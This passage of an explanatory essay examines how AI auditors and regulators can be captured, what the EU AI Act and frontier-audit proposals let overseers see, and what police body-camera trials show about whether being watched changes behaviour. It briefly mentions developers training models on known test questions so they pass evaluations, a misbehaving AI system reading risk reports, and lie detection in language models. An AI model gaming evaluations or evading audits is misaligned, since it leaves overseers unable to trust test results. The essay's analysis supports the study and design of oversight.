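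That could happen with audits of online platforms, according to Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*. They examined the European Union's Digital Services Act, Britain's Online Safety Act, what companies told the officials drafting the rules, and what auditing firms were advertising. The laws require large platforms to assess the risks from their algorithms, but give them wide freedom over how to do it. Terzis and colleagues expect traditional audit firms to have a large say in what counts as a proper assessment in practice.

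They fear that these firms will reduce difficult research to a standard checklist, or that subcontracting and tight deadlines will undermine it. A platform that passes could then truthfully say it had met the accepted standard, even though platforms and the firms they pay would have shaped much of that standard. This was a forecast made in the early days of both laws, not a finding about completed audits. Still, AI companies are in a similar position, because they know the most about how to test their models, and any standard-setter will need their help.

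### Changing who appoints, pays and overrules

Many of these critics would therefore start by changing how overseers are chosen, paid and dismissed. If a company chooses its auditor, or a president can dismiss the head of an agency, publishing the auditor's or the agency's decisions does not remove the pressure on them. There is some evidence that this approach works. In an experiment in India, pollution auditors reported more accurately after changes to how they were chosen and paid.

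In September 2026 President Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Stavros Gadinis (2026), a law professor at Berkeley, took the remark as a warning in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*. Since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* that June, he writes, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve has answered to the White House. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a new cabinet agency for AI, Senator John Thune wants an office that can block releases, and the Treasury wants an industry body that reports to one of its officials. Under each plan, the president could fire the person in charge.

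Events at CAISI, the government's testing centre (now called CAISSI), soon gave this argument some support. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the centre's staff were answering informally to a White House office, although the centre belongs to the Commerce Department.

Gadinis proposes instead that an independent board write a standard for the leading AI companies, and that auditors verify that each company meets it. He thinks the companies have already built much of what the board would need. Microsoft, for example, has internally reviewed more than 1,900 cases of sensitive uses since 2019, and in one it refused to put real-time facial recognition on police body cameras. But no independent party checks that such reviews take place.

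His model is the setting of international accounting standards. In 1973 professional accounting bodies set up a committee in London to write them, and for 25 years it was, in his words, "a club". Then the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. In 2001 a reform separated the standard-setters from the industry that funded them. Board members now worked full time, gave up their ties to accounting firms and drew their salaries from a foundation they did not control. Since 2009 a group of securities regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board, but it has no other power over the board. More than 140 jurisdictions require companies to use the standards.

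This design separates three powers that one party usually holds over a captured overseer. The industry supplies money but can't cut a member's salary, and regulators can block a nominee but can't rewrite a standard. Hassabis's plan, which Fortune (2026) describes, separates these powers less. The leading AI companies would pay for the new body, and its board would include independent experts and people from the open-source community, presumably alongside the companies' own representatives.

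An article on the legal site Lawfare also concludes that the *Slaughter* decision strengthens the case for private regulators, with a federal agency as the final check. Another Lawfare article argues that because any such agency will be under political control, a private regulator's independence has to come from its own nonprofit board. It warns that established companies would try to shape the membership rules, because these determine who bears the costs and who votes.

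Strathern's objection also applies to Gadinis's auditors. They would check that a company had followed a procedure, and that kind of evidence can become a substitute for what people care about. The force of the objection would depend largely on whether the standard required good test results or only proof that the company had run the tests.

### Why independent bodies need watching too

Accounting is also a less reassuring precedent than Gadinis suggests. The United States has had its own independent standards board, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, since 1973. The board did not prevent the scandal at Enron, an energy company that hid its debts while its auditors approved its accounts, then collapsed in 2001. Congress responded by creating another independent body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, to inspect auditors.

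*Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that the Trump administration gave the audit board new leadership in February 2026. *Donald Trump Is Kneecapping Corporate Oversight* (2026), in the left-wing magazine Jacobin, described the new members as Trump loyalists and former executives of companies they would now oversee. This account is hostile, and the new members may turn out to be strict. But the change shows that a president can influence a nominally independent board through the SEC. The standards board also depends on the SEC. According to the NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, its standards count as "generally accepted" in law because the SEC recognises them.

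Private bodies can also escape attention more easily than public ones. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) notes that the newspaper once attacked self-regulatory bodies as opaque and unaccountable, though it now thinks one may suit AI. The Council on Foreign Relations article doubts that the choice of board members has ever been enough. It proposes giving the testing itself to institutions with a record of serving the public, such as the research institute RAND for national security and the Center for Democracy & Technology for civil rights.

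Even then, outsiders would need some way to notice if those institutions began to lose their independence. Gadinis partly concedes this when he discusses OpenAI, whose nonprofit board was supposed to restrain its chief executive and failed. He concludes that a charter isn't enough and that someone outside has to inspect what happens. The board he proposes would need the same inspection. To judge its independence, people would need to know who nominated its members, where its money came from, and when somebody overruled its staff. It could publish all of that without publishing every draft and discussion, so its experts need not have the motive to conform that Prat describes.

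Formal rules would not reveal every kind of pressure, however. A telephone call to a board member may leave no record, unlike a regulator's veto over an appointment. The public learned of the testing centre's informal reporting to the White House because people who knew about it told the Associated Press.

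## The case for confidential oversight

Supporters of confidential oversight would give a second body the legal right to see what an overseer does and a legal duty to keep it secret, rather than rely on insiders to talk to reporters. They agree with Bentham and Brin that overseers need watching, but they think the public should not see most of what a watcher has to read.

The law professor Frank Pasquale called this arrangement qualified transparency, meaning disclosure only to selected bodies that must keep the information confidential. Kasia Söderlund writes in *High-risk AI transparency?* (2025) that outsiders mostly get such access through the courts, and that Pasquale wanted agencies to be able to get it without a lawsuit. *Democracy Beyond Disclosure* (2017), a Harvard dissertation, defends the general principle. It treats secrecy and transparency as complementary, so officials can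 owe the public some information and still do other work in private.

### What publication would give away

Checking whether an auditor went easy on a company requires comparing what the auditor saw with what it reported. The auditor's working papers might make that possible, but they also contain the company's secrets. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a thorough audit can involve a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), private training data and detailed security documents. Publishing these to expose a bad auditor would also give competitors and thieves access to them.

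Some of this material is dangerous as well as valuable. If a report explains how testers got around a model's safeguards, a criminal can follow the same steps. Developers already withhold details of how their models might help someone make biological or chemical weapons. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) advises them to consider, when deciding what to redact, that a misbehaving AI system might also read the report.

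Publishing a test can also spoil it. Suppose a model gives dangerous answers to 100 questions, and an evaluator's test contains 50 of them. A developer who knows the test can train the model to refuse those 50. The model then passes, although half of its dangerous answers remain. Brundage and colleagues therefore want companies to promise not to look at test questions or train on them without the auditor's consent. They also suggest planting marked data among the questions, so that auditors can detect whether a developer has trained a model on them.

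This is a good reason to keep the test questions secret, but a weaker reason to keep the rules secret. The White House could publish the deadlines and standards in its testing framework without releasing the questions, just as a teacher can hand out a syllabus without showing students the exam.

Supporters of confidentiality also expect developers to share more when the information will stay confidential. Companies already show confidential records to possible buyers, often through "clean teams", whose members see a rival's secrets but take no part in decisions where those secrets would create a conflict of interest. The AI companies that shared nonpublic information with METR might not have published the same material.

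But confidentiality alone doesn't guarantee broad access. OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information from the outside report on the Hugging Face attack. It still admitted only three researchers, for six days, to answer seven agreed questions, and did not let them query the main model involved (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*). An overseer with a legal right of access would not have had to accept those terms.

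Goyal and colleagues also tested how much inside access matters by training small neural networks as auditors and varying how much of a model each one could see, how many queries it could make and how much computing capacity it had. Extra queries and computing capacity helped the auditors more than seeing inside the model when they estimated whether it treated two groups differently. But inside access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had swapped a model's real answer for its answer to a different input. Detecting lies by large language models required access to one layer of the model's internal calculations, and further layers added little.

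The first two tasks used small models that the researchers built, so the results may not carry over to the largest systems. Still, the results suggest that outsiders can do some audits without a company's secrets, and that confidential access is most useful when the company may be cheating.

### Who may see what under the AI Act

Söderlund argues that the European Union's AI Act puts qualified transparency into law. European law protects information as a trade secret if it is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it that way. This protection can last forever, and Söderlund notes that AI companies have used it to hide discrimination and carelessness as well as honest inventions.

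A whistleblower may sometimes reveal a trade secret lawfully, but then it is no longer secret. Disclosure to a regulator avoids this problem. The law on trade secrets lets other laws require companies to give them to public authorities in the public interest, and the AI Act does so. Article 78 of the Act then requires everyone involved in enforcement to respect the confidentiality of what they obtain, including source code. The Act gives different bodies different access:

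| Body | What it may see |
|---|---|
| Market surveillance authorities (national regulators) | Documentation and training and test data for high-risk systems; source code as a last resort |
| Notified bodies (certifiers that governments accredit) | Largely the same documentation, and further tests, but no source code |
| Authorities that protect fundamental rights, such as data protection agencies | Documentation for certain high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, when their work requires it |
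| AI Office | Documentation for general-purpose models, and anything else it needs to assess compliance |
| Scientific panel of independent experts | The same documentation, when the experts need it to help the AI Office or a national regulator |

An early draft would have let notified bodies see source code too. Söderlund thinks lawmakers removed this provision because AI companies doubted that those bodies could keep secrets. If she is right, promising confidentiality gets overseers more access only when the companies believe the promise.

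The largest gap Söderlund finds is that many high-risk systems may go on sale without any outside examination. A medical device that contains AI has to pass a notified body's assessment. But once the technical standards are ready, the makers of most other high-risk systems, including those for hiring or public benefits, can assess their own systems. National regulators can investigate afterwards, if they choose to and have the staff. Söderlund points to the underfunded agencies that enforce Europe's privacy law as a warning. She adds that some governments may have political reasons to scale back their regulators' work, which would make it easier for companies to deploy systems that break the rules. Even a well-funded regulator may learn little from a model whose own developers can't explain its decisions.

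Events since 2025 have supported her worry about capacity. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (July 2026) reported that the EU's unit for evaluating models had 36 staff. In the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, lawmakers conceded that technical standards and national enforcement arrangements were late. They postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. The confidentiality duty has applied since August 2025, well before much of the scrutiny it is meant to allow.

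Oversight of general-purpose models is further along. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that on 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to the companies that make these models. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which give it sources besides the companies.

The amendments also moved some power from national regulators to the AI Office. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the Office now also oversees AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. This makes it harder for one lax government to spare a company, but oversight now depends more on the honesty of a single office.

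The Act does more to help these bodies oversee companies than to oversee the bodies themselves. National authorities supervise the notified bodies, and governments must ensure that their regulators are impartial. But Söderlund cites a complaint that nobody at EU level can revise a national regulator's decisions, whereas a European board can do so under the privacy law.

### Full reports for a few, summaries for the rest

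Brundage and colleagues propose a more detailed plan for who reads what. An auditor would write a report on a company's safety and security, explaining what the auditor examined, what was left out and why, how the auditor reached its conclusions, and how confident it is in them. The company's board and relevant executives would get the full report, as would regulators "in some cases". Other employees and government bodies could get a lightly redacted version. The public would get a summary and the auditor's statement that the summary is fair. If the company and the auditor disagreed about redactions, an arbitrator or a standard-setting body would decide.

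The summary would also include a rating, on a scale of four assurance levels, of how much the auditor had taken on trust. At the lowest level, an audit lasts a few weeks to a few months, costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000 and relies heavily on the company's own statements. At the second, auditors gather their own evidence over several months and can catch a company that reported only its favourable test results. The highest is meant to withstand a company actively trying to deceive its auditors. Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels infeasible for now.

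The weak point of this plan is the phrase "in some cases". If regulators don't receive the full report, only the auditor and the company it audited can compare it with the public summary, and both may prefer a flattering summary. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* avoids this problem by having companies send regulators reports that are as complete as reasonably possible, with a separate confidential annex on threats from insiders.

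Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit that could inspect audits and withdraw an auditor's accreditation. At their third assurance level, an oversight body receives the unredacted reports. Reading those reports requires no new technology, so it could begin before the rest of that level becomes feasible. Several of the proposal's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI. Those organisations might gain business from the proposal, but they would also risk losing their accreditation.

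### When nobody can see the watcher

The main objection to confidential oversight is that the industry or a politician could capture the watcher without anyone noticing. A review of Brian Kogelmann's *Secret Government* on the Independent Institute's website lists protection against capture by special interests among the benefits of openness. The book is mostly about the costs of publicity, so even a critic of openness has to weigh this benefit.

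Söderlund retells an example from Pasquale. In 2012 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating whether Google had rigged its search results to favour its own services. Soon after a recommendation to sue, the FTC closed the case and published only a short statement. Pasquale suspected that political appointees had overruled the recommendation. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion after investigating similar allegations. The two regulators apply different laws, so the fine doesn't prove that the FTC was captured. But the public had too little information to tell whether the FTC had been captured or was just being cautious.

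The same could happen with AI. Stanciuc reports that in December 2026 the European Commission was assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic about attacks by their agents. If the Commission drops the matter, outsiders who can't read the replies will struggle to judge whether it was lenient.

One reply is to rotate the watchers, so that no official or auditor deals with the same company for long. Brundage and colleagues propose a related safeguard, a cooling-off period for people who move between AI companies and auditing firms. But a newcomer needs time to understand a company, and Brundage and colleagues rely on engagements that last several years in their own plan for deeper audits. They would also let recent employees of AI companies work on audits in narrow technical roles, because experts are so scarce.

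Another reply is to send the same confidential report to several bodies with different loyalties. Suppose each body acts on half the abuses it learns about. If three bodies decide independently, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.5<sup>3</sup>, or 87.5%, about the same as for the hundred casual readers in the earlier example. But if all three answer to the same president, one order could silence them, and the chance may be no better than with a single body. Brundage and colleagues would therefore let several governments appoint and remove board members of their auditor of auditors, and would fund it from several sources. More recipients also make leaks more likely. If each had a 2% chance of leaking a report, ten would have an 18% chance of at least one leak.

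Some secrets also become less dangerous with time, so they can be published later. Details of a security hole matter much less once the company has fixed it, whereas instructions for making a biological weapon stay dangerous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the philosopher David Luban's view that the best way to get policies fit for publicity is to make publicity more likely. An official who expects historians to read her files in five years has some reason to behave well now, though less if she plans to retire before then.

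The reply that gives up the least secrecy is to publish the procedure and withhold the findings. In *Democratic Secrecy*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1999) discusses when a democracy may keep secrets. *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* summarises one of his conditions as "second order publicity about first order secrecy", meaning that the public should know that officials are keeping something secret and be able to debate whether they should, without seeing the secret itself. Brundage and colleagues apply a similar rule to audits. They would often keep an audit's scope confidential, but disclose who carried it out, when, why and how.

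This would have helped in the Google case, where the FTC could have published the recommendation, the commissioners' decision and the reasons for any disagreement without revealing how Google ranks websites. But a captured watcher can follow a published procedure and still write a dishonest report. Only someone who reads the findings could detect that, so published procedures work best when a second person also reads the findings in confidence.

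Supporters of public scrutiny, sceptics and supporters of confidential oversight disagree mainly on four questions. The first is whether recording changes what overseers do, or only what they allow the record to show. The second is who controls the recording, because an overseer who can switch it off can leave out the worst moments. The third is who controls its release. Brin would give that control to the public, and Pasquale to officials sworn to secrecy. The fourth is whether anyone who sees the record will act on it.

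## What the police body-camera trials found

The best evidence on whether recording changes what people with power do comes from the police. Since 2012 researchers have handed out body-worn cameras by lottery in the United States, Britain, Brazil and several other countries. In some places officers with cameras used less than half as much force as officers without them, while in others they used as much or slightly more.

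### Rialto and the early optimism

*The Effect of Police Body-Worn Cameras on Use of Force* (Ariel, Farrar and Sutherland, 2014) describes the first randomized trial, which began in February 2012 in Rialto, a Californian city of about 100,000 people. A weekly lottery determined whether officers wore cameras on each twelve-hour shift. Over a year, they wore them on 489 shifts and went without on 499. All 54 of the city's frontline officers took part, and Farrar was their chief. On camera shifts, officers had to record every encounter with the public, except those involving informants or sexual assaults on children, and they told people that they were filming.

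The researchers counted an incident as force if an officer went beyond a basic hold, for example by using pepper spray, a baton, a Taser, a dog or a gun. There were 17 such incidents on shifts without cameras and 8 on shifts with them. Complaints against officers dropped from 24 in the year before the trial to 3 during it. *The Effect of Police Body Cameras* (2015), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, said that cameras "sharply reduce" both force and complaints. Later that year, after bystanders had filmed several police shootings, the US Justice Department awarded over $23 million for camera programmes. A national survey found that 95% of large police departments had cameras or intended to get them.

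The fall in force is less certain than this reception suggests, because it depends on only 25 incidents. Ariel and colleagues estimate that officers used force 2.08 times as often without cameras, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of effects that fits the data reasonably well) from 0.91 to 4.78, so cameras might have cut force by almost 80% or increased it by about 10%. However, the same paper also compares average rates of force, and the interval for that difference excludes zero, meaning no difference. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime programmes, lists the difference as statistically significant.

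The evidence on complaints is weaker still, because it doesn't come from the random assignment of cameras to shifts. Of the three complaints during the trial, two concerned shifts with cameras and one a shift without. The large fall appears only in the comparison with earlier years, so anything else that changed in Rialto in 2012 could have caused it.

Force also fell on the shifts without cameras. Rialto's officers had previously used force about 65 times a year, so half the shifts would normally have produced about 33 incidents, but the shifts without cameras produced 17. Ariel and colleagues suggest that officers learned restraint on camera shifts and kept it up on the others. If so, the cameras reduced force by more than the comparison between shifts shows. But the same pattern would appear if some other change had reduced force across the department, or if officers had started reporting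 less of the force they used, which the researchers concede they could not rule out.

### Washington and the ten-trial average

A much larger trial followed in Washington, DC. Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock (2017), in *Evaluating the Effects of Police Body-Worn Cameras*, assigned cameras to individual officers instead of shifts, so no officer was supposed to alternate between wearing one and not. Of 2,224 officers, 1,189 got cameras and 1,035 did not. The city introduced the cameras district by district from June 2015, and the researchers measured the first seven months in each district. They published their analysis plan before seeing any data, so they could not choose whichever calculation gave the most striking result. Two teams then did the calculations separately.

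Officers in the camera group did use their cameras, uploading about 665 videos each per year, compared with 14 in the other group. Yet the two groups behaved almost identically. The main analysis covers the 1,922 officers in the city's seven police districts and excludes special units. Officers without cameras reported 807 uses of force a year per 1,000 officers, and those with cameras reported about 74 more. The confidence interval for the difference runs from about 95 fewer (12%) to 250 more (31%).

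The Washington trial rules out a fall in force of half, as in Rialto, but not smaller effects. Cameras could have reduced force by a tenth, and the trial would probably have missed it. They could also have increased it by a quarter. The result is often summarised as "cameras don't work", which therefore claims too much. The effect on complaints is also uncertain. There were 280 a year per 1,000 officers without cameras and 57 more with them, with a confidence interval that by the usual formula runs from 24 fewer to 138 more. To check whether an early improvement had worn off as officers got used to the cameras, Yokum and colleagues compared the groups over the first 90 days and found no difference then either.

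Meanwhile, the Rialto researchers repeated their experiment elsewhere. *Wearing Body Cameras Increases Assaults Against Officers* (Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues, 2016) pooled ten trials in several countries, as the researchers had planned before the results came in. According to CrimeSolutions, the trials covered 2,122 officers in eight police departments. On average, cameras had no statistically significant effect on police use of force, and the rate of assaults on officers was 14% higher when cameras were present.

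An average near zero can hide real effects that cancel out. Yokum and colleagues note that force rose at some of the ten sites and fell at others, and a follow-up analysis linked the difference to how much discretion officers had over recording. *Contagious Accountability* (Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues, 2016) found the same pattern of complaints as in Rialto. Complaints fell after the trials began, but the researchers detected no difference between officers with and without cameras. CrimeSolutions' *Body-worn Cameras* gives an Australian trial its lowest kind of rating, "Negative Effects", for both force and complaints.

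### Santa Catarina

The most favourable large trial took place in Santa Catarina, a state in southern Brazil. In *Monitoring Technology*, Barbosa, Fetzer and colleagues (2021) thought earlier researchers had been wrong to compare officers or shifts. Force happens when a group of officers meets a member of the public, and one camera can film them all, so the researchers wanted to compare dispatches (each time officers attend an incident) instead.

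The researchers couldn't randomly assign cameras for each emergency call, so they used police records of which officers usually attended calls together to decide how many officers should get cameras. Most dispatches involved two officers. If half the officers had worn cameras, about three-quarters of dispatches would have had at least one, leaving few without a camera for comparison. The researchers gave cameras to a third of the officers (150 of 445), which put at least one camera at 58% of dispatches. On two randomly chosen days each week, no officers starting a shift got a camera. Dispatchers did not know which officers had cameras.

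The trial ran in five police precincts for fourteen weeks from September 2018. Officers reported using force in 0.69% of dispatches without a camera and 0.26% of those with one, a fall of 61.2%. A broader index that also covers handcuffing, arrests and charges such as resisting the police fell by 47%. The cameras seem to have had these effects even though officers recorded only 24% of the dispatches where they were supposed to have one. Some of the other dispatches needed no recording because the officers never met anyone.

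Force was rare, however, so these percentages come from few events. The main analysis covers 13,274 dispatches, which implies about 60 uses of force. The estimated fall is 0.425 percentage points, with a standard error (a measure of how much chance could shift the estimate) of 0.157 points. The resulting interval runs from a fall of about 17% to one of more than 100%, which is impossible and reflects how little data there was. The researchers also reshuffled the camera assignments on a computer, and chance alone produced a gap this large less than 1% of the time. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, but the true fall could be much smaller than 61%.

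Barbosa and colleagues also checked whether officers with cameras had avoided trouble. They found no sign that these officers worked in richer or calmer neighbourhoods, took longer to arrive or started fewer encounters themselves.

### What the studies show together

The figures for Rialto, Washington and Santa Catarina are converted from the published results to put the main estimates on the same scale.

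| Study | Basis | Change in force with cameras | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rialto | 988 shifts | −52% | −79% to +10% |
| Washington, DC | 1,922 officers | +9% | −12% to +31% |
| Santa Catarina | 13,274 dispatches | −61% | −100% to −17% |
| Campbell review | 30 studies | −7% | −20% to +8% |

Rialto's interval is wide enough to overlap with all the others, so its result need not conflict with Washington's. The intervals for Washington and Santa Catarina don't overlap, so either cameras had different effects in the two places or the two trials measured different things.

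The last row comes from Lum, Koper and colleagues (2020), in *Body‐worn cameras’ effects on police officers and citizen behavior*, a review for the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes systematic reviews of social policy. They looked for every controlled study completed by September 2019 and found 30, most of them American. Police use of force fell by 6.8% on average, but the data also fit a rise of almost 8%. Complaints fell by 16.6%, and the data fit a fall of anywhere from 0.7% to 30%. Results varied so much between studies that Lum and colleagues think cameras may help, harm or do nothing, depending on circumstances that researchers don't yet understand well.

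Newer work has not settled the matter. *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis Findings* (Jefferys, Crubaugh and colleagues, 2025) combined 18 American studies of police reform. After the reforms, force was 11% lower (interval from 25% lower to 5% higher) and complaints were 18% lower (interval from 39% lower to 12% higher). These are not estimates for cameras alone, because only ten of the studies concerned cameras and the rest covered training, hiring rules and other measures. The data end in 2021 and leave out Brazil. As of July 2026, the summary in *Body-worn cameras*, from Britain's College of Policing, still drew on a meta-analysis of 30 studies.

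Jefferys and colleagues also calculated the range of effects a department trying a similar reform might expect, which is wider than the uncertainty about the average effect. For use of force, it runs from a 35% fall to a 22% rise. A police chief who buys cameras because they work on average could therefore see force rise, though a fall is more likely.

### When one camera films two officers

The leading explanation for the weak results is contamination, which occurs when officers with and without cameras work together and the difference between the two groups shrinks. Suppose officers use force in 10 of every 1,000 dispatches when no camera is present and in 4 when one is. Half the officers wear cameras, and they all work in random pairs. Officers with cameras always have one present, so their rate is 4. Officers without cameras are paired with a camera wearer half the time, so their rate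 is 7, the average of 10 and 4. A researcher who compares the two groups will report that cameras reduce the use of force by 43%, though the true reduction is 60%.

Barbosa and colleagues tested this idea by analysing their own data as earlier researchers would have done. The estimated fall in use of force shrank from 61.2% to 26.5% when they compared officers with and without cameras, ignoring which officers had responded together, and to about 16% when they compared days with and without cameras. Neither smaller estimate was statistically distinguishable from zero. When they added up each officer's record over the whole trial, as Yokum and colleagues had done, the estimate fell further, and the Washington result lay within its margin of error. So a trial no larger than the one in Santa Catarina could also have found no significant effect there if it had used Washington's design.

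This is the best test of any explanation for the conflicting results, but contamination doesn't seem to fully account for them. In Santa Catarina only a third of officers had cameras, so officers without one would have had a filming partner about a third of the time. By the arithmetic above, that should have reduced a 61% fall to about 50%, not 26.5%. Barbosa and colleagues also blame noise, since averaging over officers or days loses detail and makes the estimates less precise.

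Their comparison of days also replicates Rialto's design poorly. On camera days in Santa Catarina, 42% of dispatches still had no camera, which alone would have weakened the result. On Rialto's camera shifts, every frontline officer wore one, so contamination there, and in the ten trials that copied its design, would have to come from officers staying on their best behaviour out of habit after they took the cameras off. On days without cameras in the Brazilian trial, officers who normally wore one still wrote fuller reports than their colleagues, but there was no detectable difference in force. This is only weak evidence against Ariel and colleagues' account of Rialto, because a sample of some 4,400 dispatches would normally include only about 30 uses of force.

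Contamination probably affected the Washington trial. Yokum and colleagues found that at least one officer from the camera group attended about 70% of a large sample of calls. But contamination would have had to be severe to hide an effect as large as Santa Catarina's. If Washington's officers had worked in random pairs, a true fall of 60% would have appeared as a fall of 43%, far outside the trial's interval. On the same assumption, the largest fall that the interval allows, 12%, would correspond to a true fall of about 21%. Cameras in Washington therefore had at most a modest effect, unless violent incidents drew many more officers than usual, in which case almost every incident might have had a camera present.

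One way around the problem is to give cameras to every officer in some areas and none in others. Barbosa and colleagues did something close to this by comparing their five precincts with others in the state that had no cameras, before and after the trial began. Use of force fell by 46% relative to the other precincts. That estimate is imprecise, and because the precincts were not chosen at random, other differences between them could have affected it. Still, it suggests that the main result is not an artifact of comparing dispatches.

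### Departments with less to fix

Cameras can't prevent much misconduct where there is little to begin with. In the late 1990s the Justice Department found a pattern of excessive force in Washington's police. The city agreed to reforms in 2001, and an independent monitor tracked their progress until 2008. An audit in 2015, the year the camera trial began, found the reforms still in place. Yokum and colleagues suggest that this supervision, together with the attention that a capital's police attract, had already removed many of the problems that cameras might have solved. Similarly, watching an AI auditor that already has a good record could do little to improve its behavior.

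Brazil is much more violent than the United States. Police there killed 6,145 people in 2021, according to figures that Barbosa and colleagues cite. American police killed just over 1,200 in 2024, in a country with a larger population. Santa Catarina is one of Brazil's least violent states, but its murder rate is about twice the American average.

Nobody has tested this explanation by running the same trial in strict and lax departments. The closest evidence is a comparison of neighbourhoods within Santa Catarina. Cameras reduced the use of force by 1.06 percentage points where officers had used more force before the trial, and by 0.27 points elsewhere. In the 2025 version of the paper, Barbosa and colleagues report that this difference is larger than chance would explain. However, even if cameras cut force by the same percentage everywhere, the fall in points would be largest where officers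 had used the most force. The comparison therefore shows where cameras prevent the most incidents, but not that officers there respond more strongly to them.

Body cameras may also have added little because people in Washington often film officers on their phones and the city has many fixed cameras. But Yokum and colleagues looked separately at force used at night, when fewer of these other cameras would have a clear view, and still found no effect.

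Supervision may work in the opposite direction once a department has cameras. In Santa Catarina, senior officers strongly supported the trial, and supervisors watched recordings even when no one had complained, using them to assess and train their staff. Very little of the footage became public, so if the cameras restrained officers, it was more likely because they feared their superiors than because they feared the press. Barbosa and colleagues warn that other departments may need equally firm supervision to get similar results. But they did not vary the supervision, so they can't say how much of the fall it caused.

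Willingness may matter as well. In the review by Jefferys and colleagues, force and complaints fell by 31% in the two studies where officers or departments had volunteered, and hardly changed in the ten where participation was compulsory. Both voluntary studies used lotteries, so the fall isn't simply due to calmer officers signing up. But there were only two such studies, and the gap between the voluntary and compulsory results could be due to chance. If the gap is real, watching officials may do less to restrain those who are reluctant to be watched.

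### Changes in the reports

The figures for force in Rialto, Washington and Santa Catarina all come from officers' own reports. Ariel and colleagues cite an older estimate that officers use force twice as often as official records show, with milder force making up most of the difference. An officer who knows a recording exists has a stronger reason to report a shove they would otherwise have left out. Cameras could therefore reduce force while increasing the number of reports.

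Suppose, for example, that officers use force 100 times and report 50 of those uses. If cameras cut the uses of force to 80 but raise the share reported to 65%, the official count rises from 50 to 52 even though force has fallen by a fifth. Yokum and colleagues accept that something like this could have happened in Washington. But they think a large hidden fall is implausible, because cameras would have had to greatly reduce unreported force while leaving reported force almost unchanged.

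The Brazilian trial provides indirect evidence that cameras make officers report more. When a camera was present, 5.9% fewer reports lacked basic details of the incident, and officers recorded domestic violence 69% more often. It seems unlikely that the cameras caused more domestic violence, so officers were probably writing down cases they would otherwise have left out. If they became equally candid about their use of force, the true fall in force was larger than 61%. But officers risk less by reporting someone else's crime than by reporting their own conduct, and an officer who filmed only a quarter of dispatches could still leave a blow out of a report on the others.

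A count that does not depend on officers would settle the question. Barbosa and colleagues cite a study in São Paulo state that used independent measures of police violence and found reductions of a similar size. That study relied on the order in which precincts received cameras rather than on random assignment.

Complaints fell by an average of 16.6%, but Lum and colleagues say it is unclear whether this reflects better encounters or a change in who complains. Officers tend to like cameras as protection against false accusations, and if cameras mainly discourage those, complaints would fall without any change in how officers behave. Complaints would also fall if people with a genuine grievance assumed that the police would use the footage against them. None of the trials can separate these possibilities, so the fall is weak evidence of better conduct, even though it is the only statistically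 significant benefit in the Campbell review's headline results.

### Who changes, the officer or the suspect?

A police camera also films the person facing the officer. Someone who knows this may stay calmer, giving the officer less reason to use force. A drop in force for this reason would be a benefit, but little evidence that watching officials restrains them.

Barbosa and colleagues tried to separate the cameras' effect on officers from their effect on the public by comparing junior and senior officers who wore them. Members of the public see the camera either way and usually can't tell an officer's rank. If cameras changed only the public's behaviour, the wearer's rank shouldn't matter. When junior officers wore the camera, the use of force fell by 0.47 percentage points, a clear effect. When senior officers wore it, the estimated fall was 0.30 points, but the data are also consistent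 with no fall. The researchers take this as a sign that officers changed their behaviour, perhaps because juniors worry more about their careers. The evidence isn't strong, because the estimate for senior officers is so imprecise that the true effect could easily be the same as for juniors.

Other findings also cast doubt on the idea that cameras calm the public. Lum and colleagues cite three studies in which most people did not remember whether the officer they had met was wearing a camera, and a camera can't calm people who don't notice it. Assaults on officers rose in the ten-trial study, which is also hard to reconcile with a calming effect. Ariel and his colleagues proposed that officers on film may become so self-conscious that they hesitate to take control, and so get attacked more often. The average rise in assaults in the Campbell review was 15.9%, but the confidence interval runs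 from a fall of 4.9% to a rise of 41.3%, so cameras may not increase assaults at all.

The evidence is more reassuring on whether cameras make officers less proactive. Lum and colleagues found no consistent change in arrests or in how often officers initiated encounters, and precincts in Santa Catarina handled about as many incidents as before.

Many departments now issue cameras to every officer, so researchers have fewer chances to compare officers with and without them. Some have begun to vary what happens to the footage instead. *Does automated feedback impact the acceptability of AI-generated police body worn camera review?* describes six-month trials in two Arizona police departments in 2024, in which a lottery assigned officers to Truleo, an AI program that reviews their recordings. The trials included 35 officers in one town and 55 in the other. If they reported using force as often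 as officers in Washington, these 90 officers would report only about 36 incidents in six months, too few to detect any but a very large change. A larger trial of this kind could show whether officers respond to the camera itself or to the prospect that someone will watch the recording.

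## Who decides when the recording is on

Most police cameras stay on standby until the officer presses a button, and officers often don't press it, as in Santa Catarina. If officers skip encounters at random, there is less footage to review, but it is still representative. If they skip the worst encounters, the footage can miss the abuse even when the recording rate is high. For example, if an officer films 95 of 100 encounters and the other five are the ones in which he hit someone without cause, his recording rate is 95% but none of his abuse is recorded.

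### Ten trials, sorted by who controlled the button

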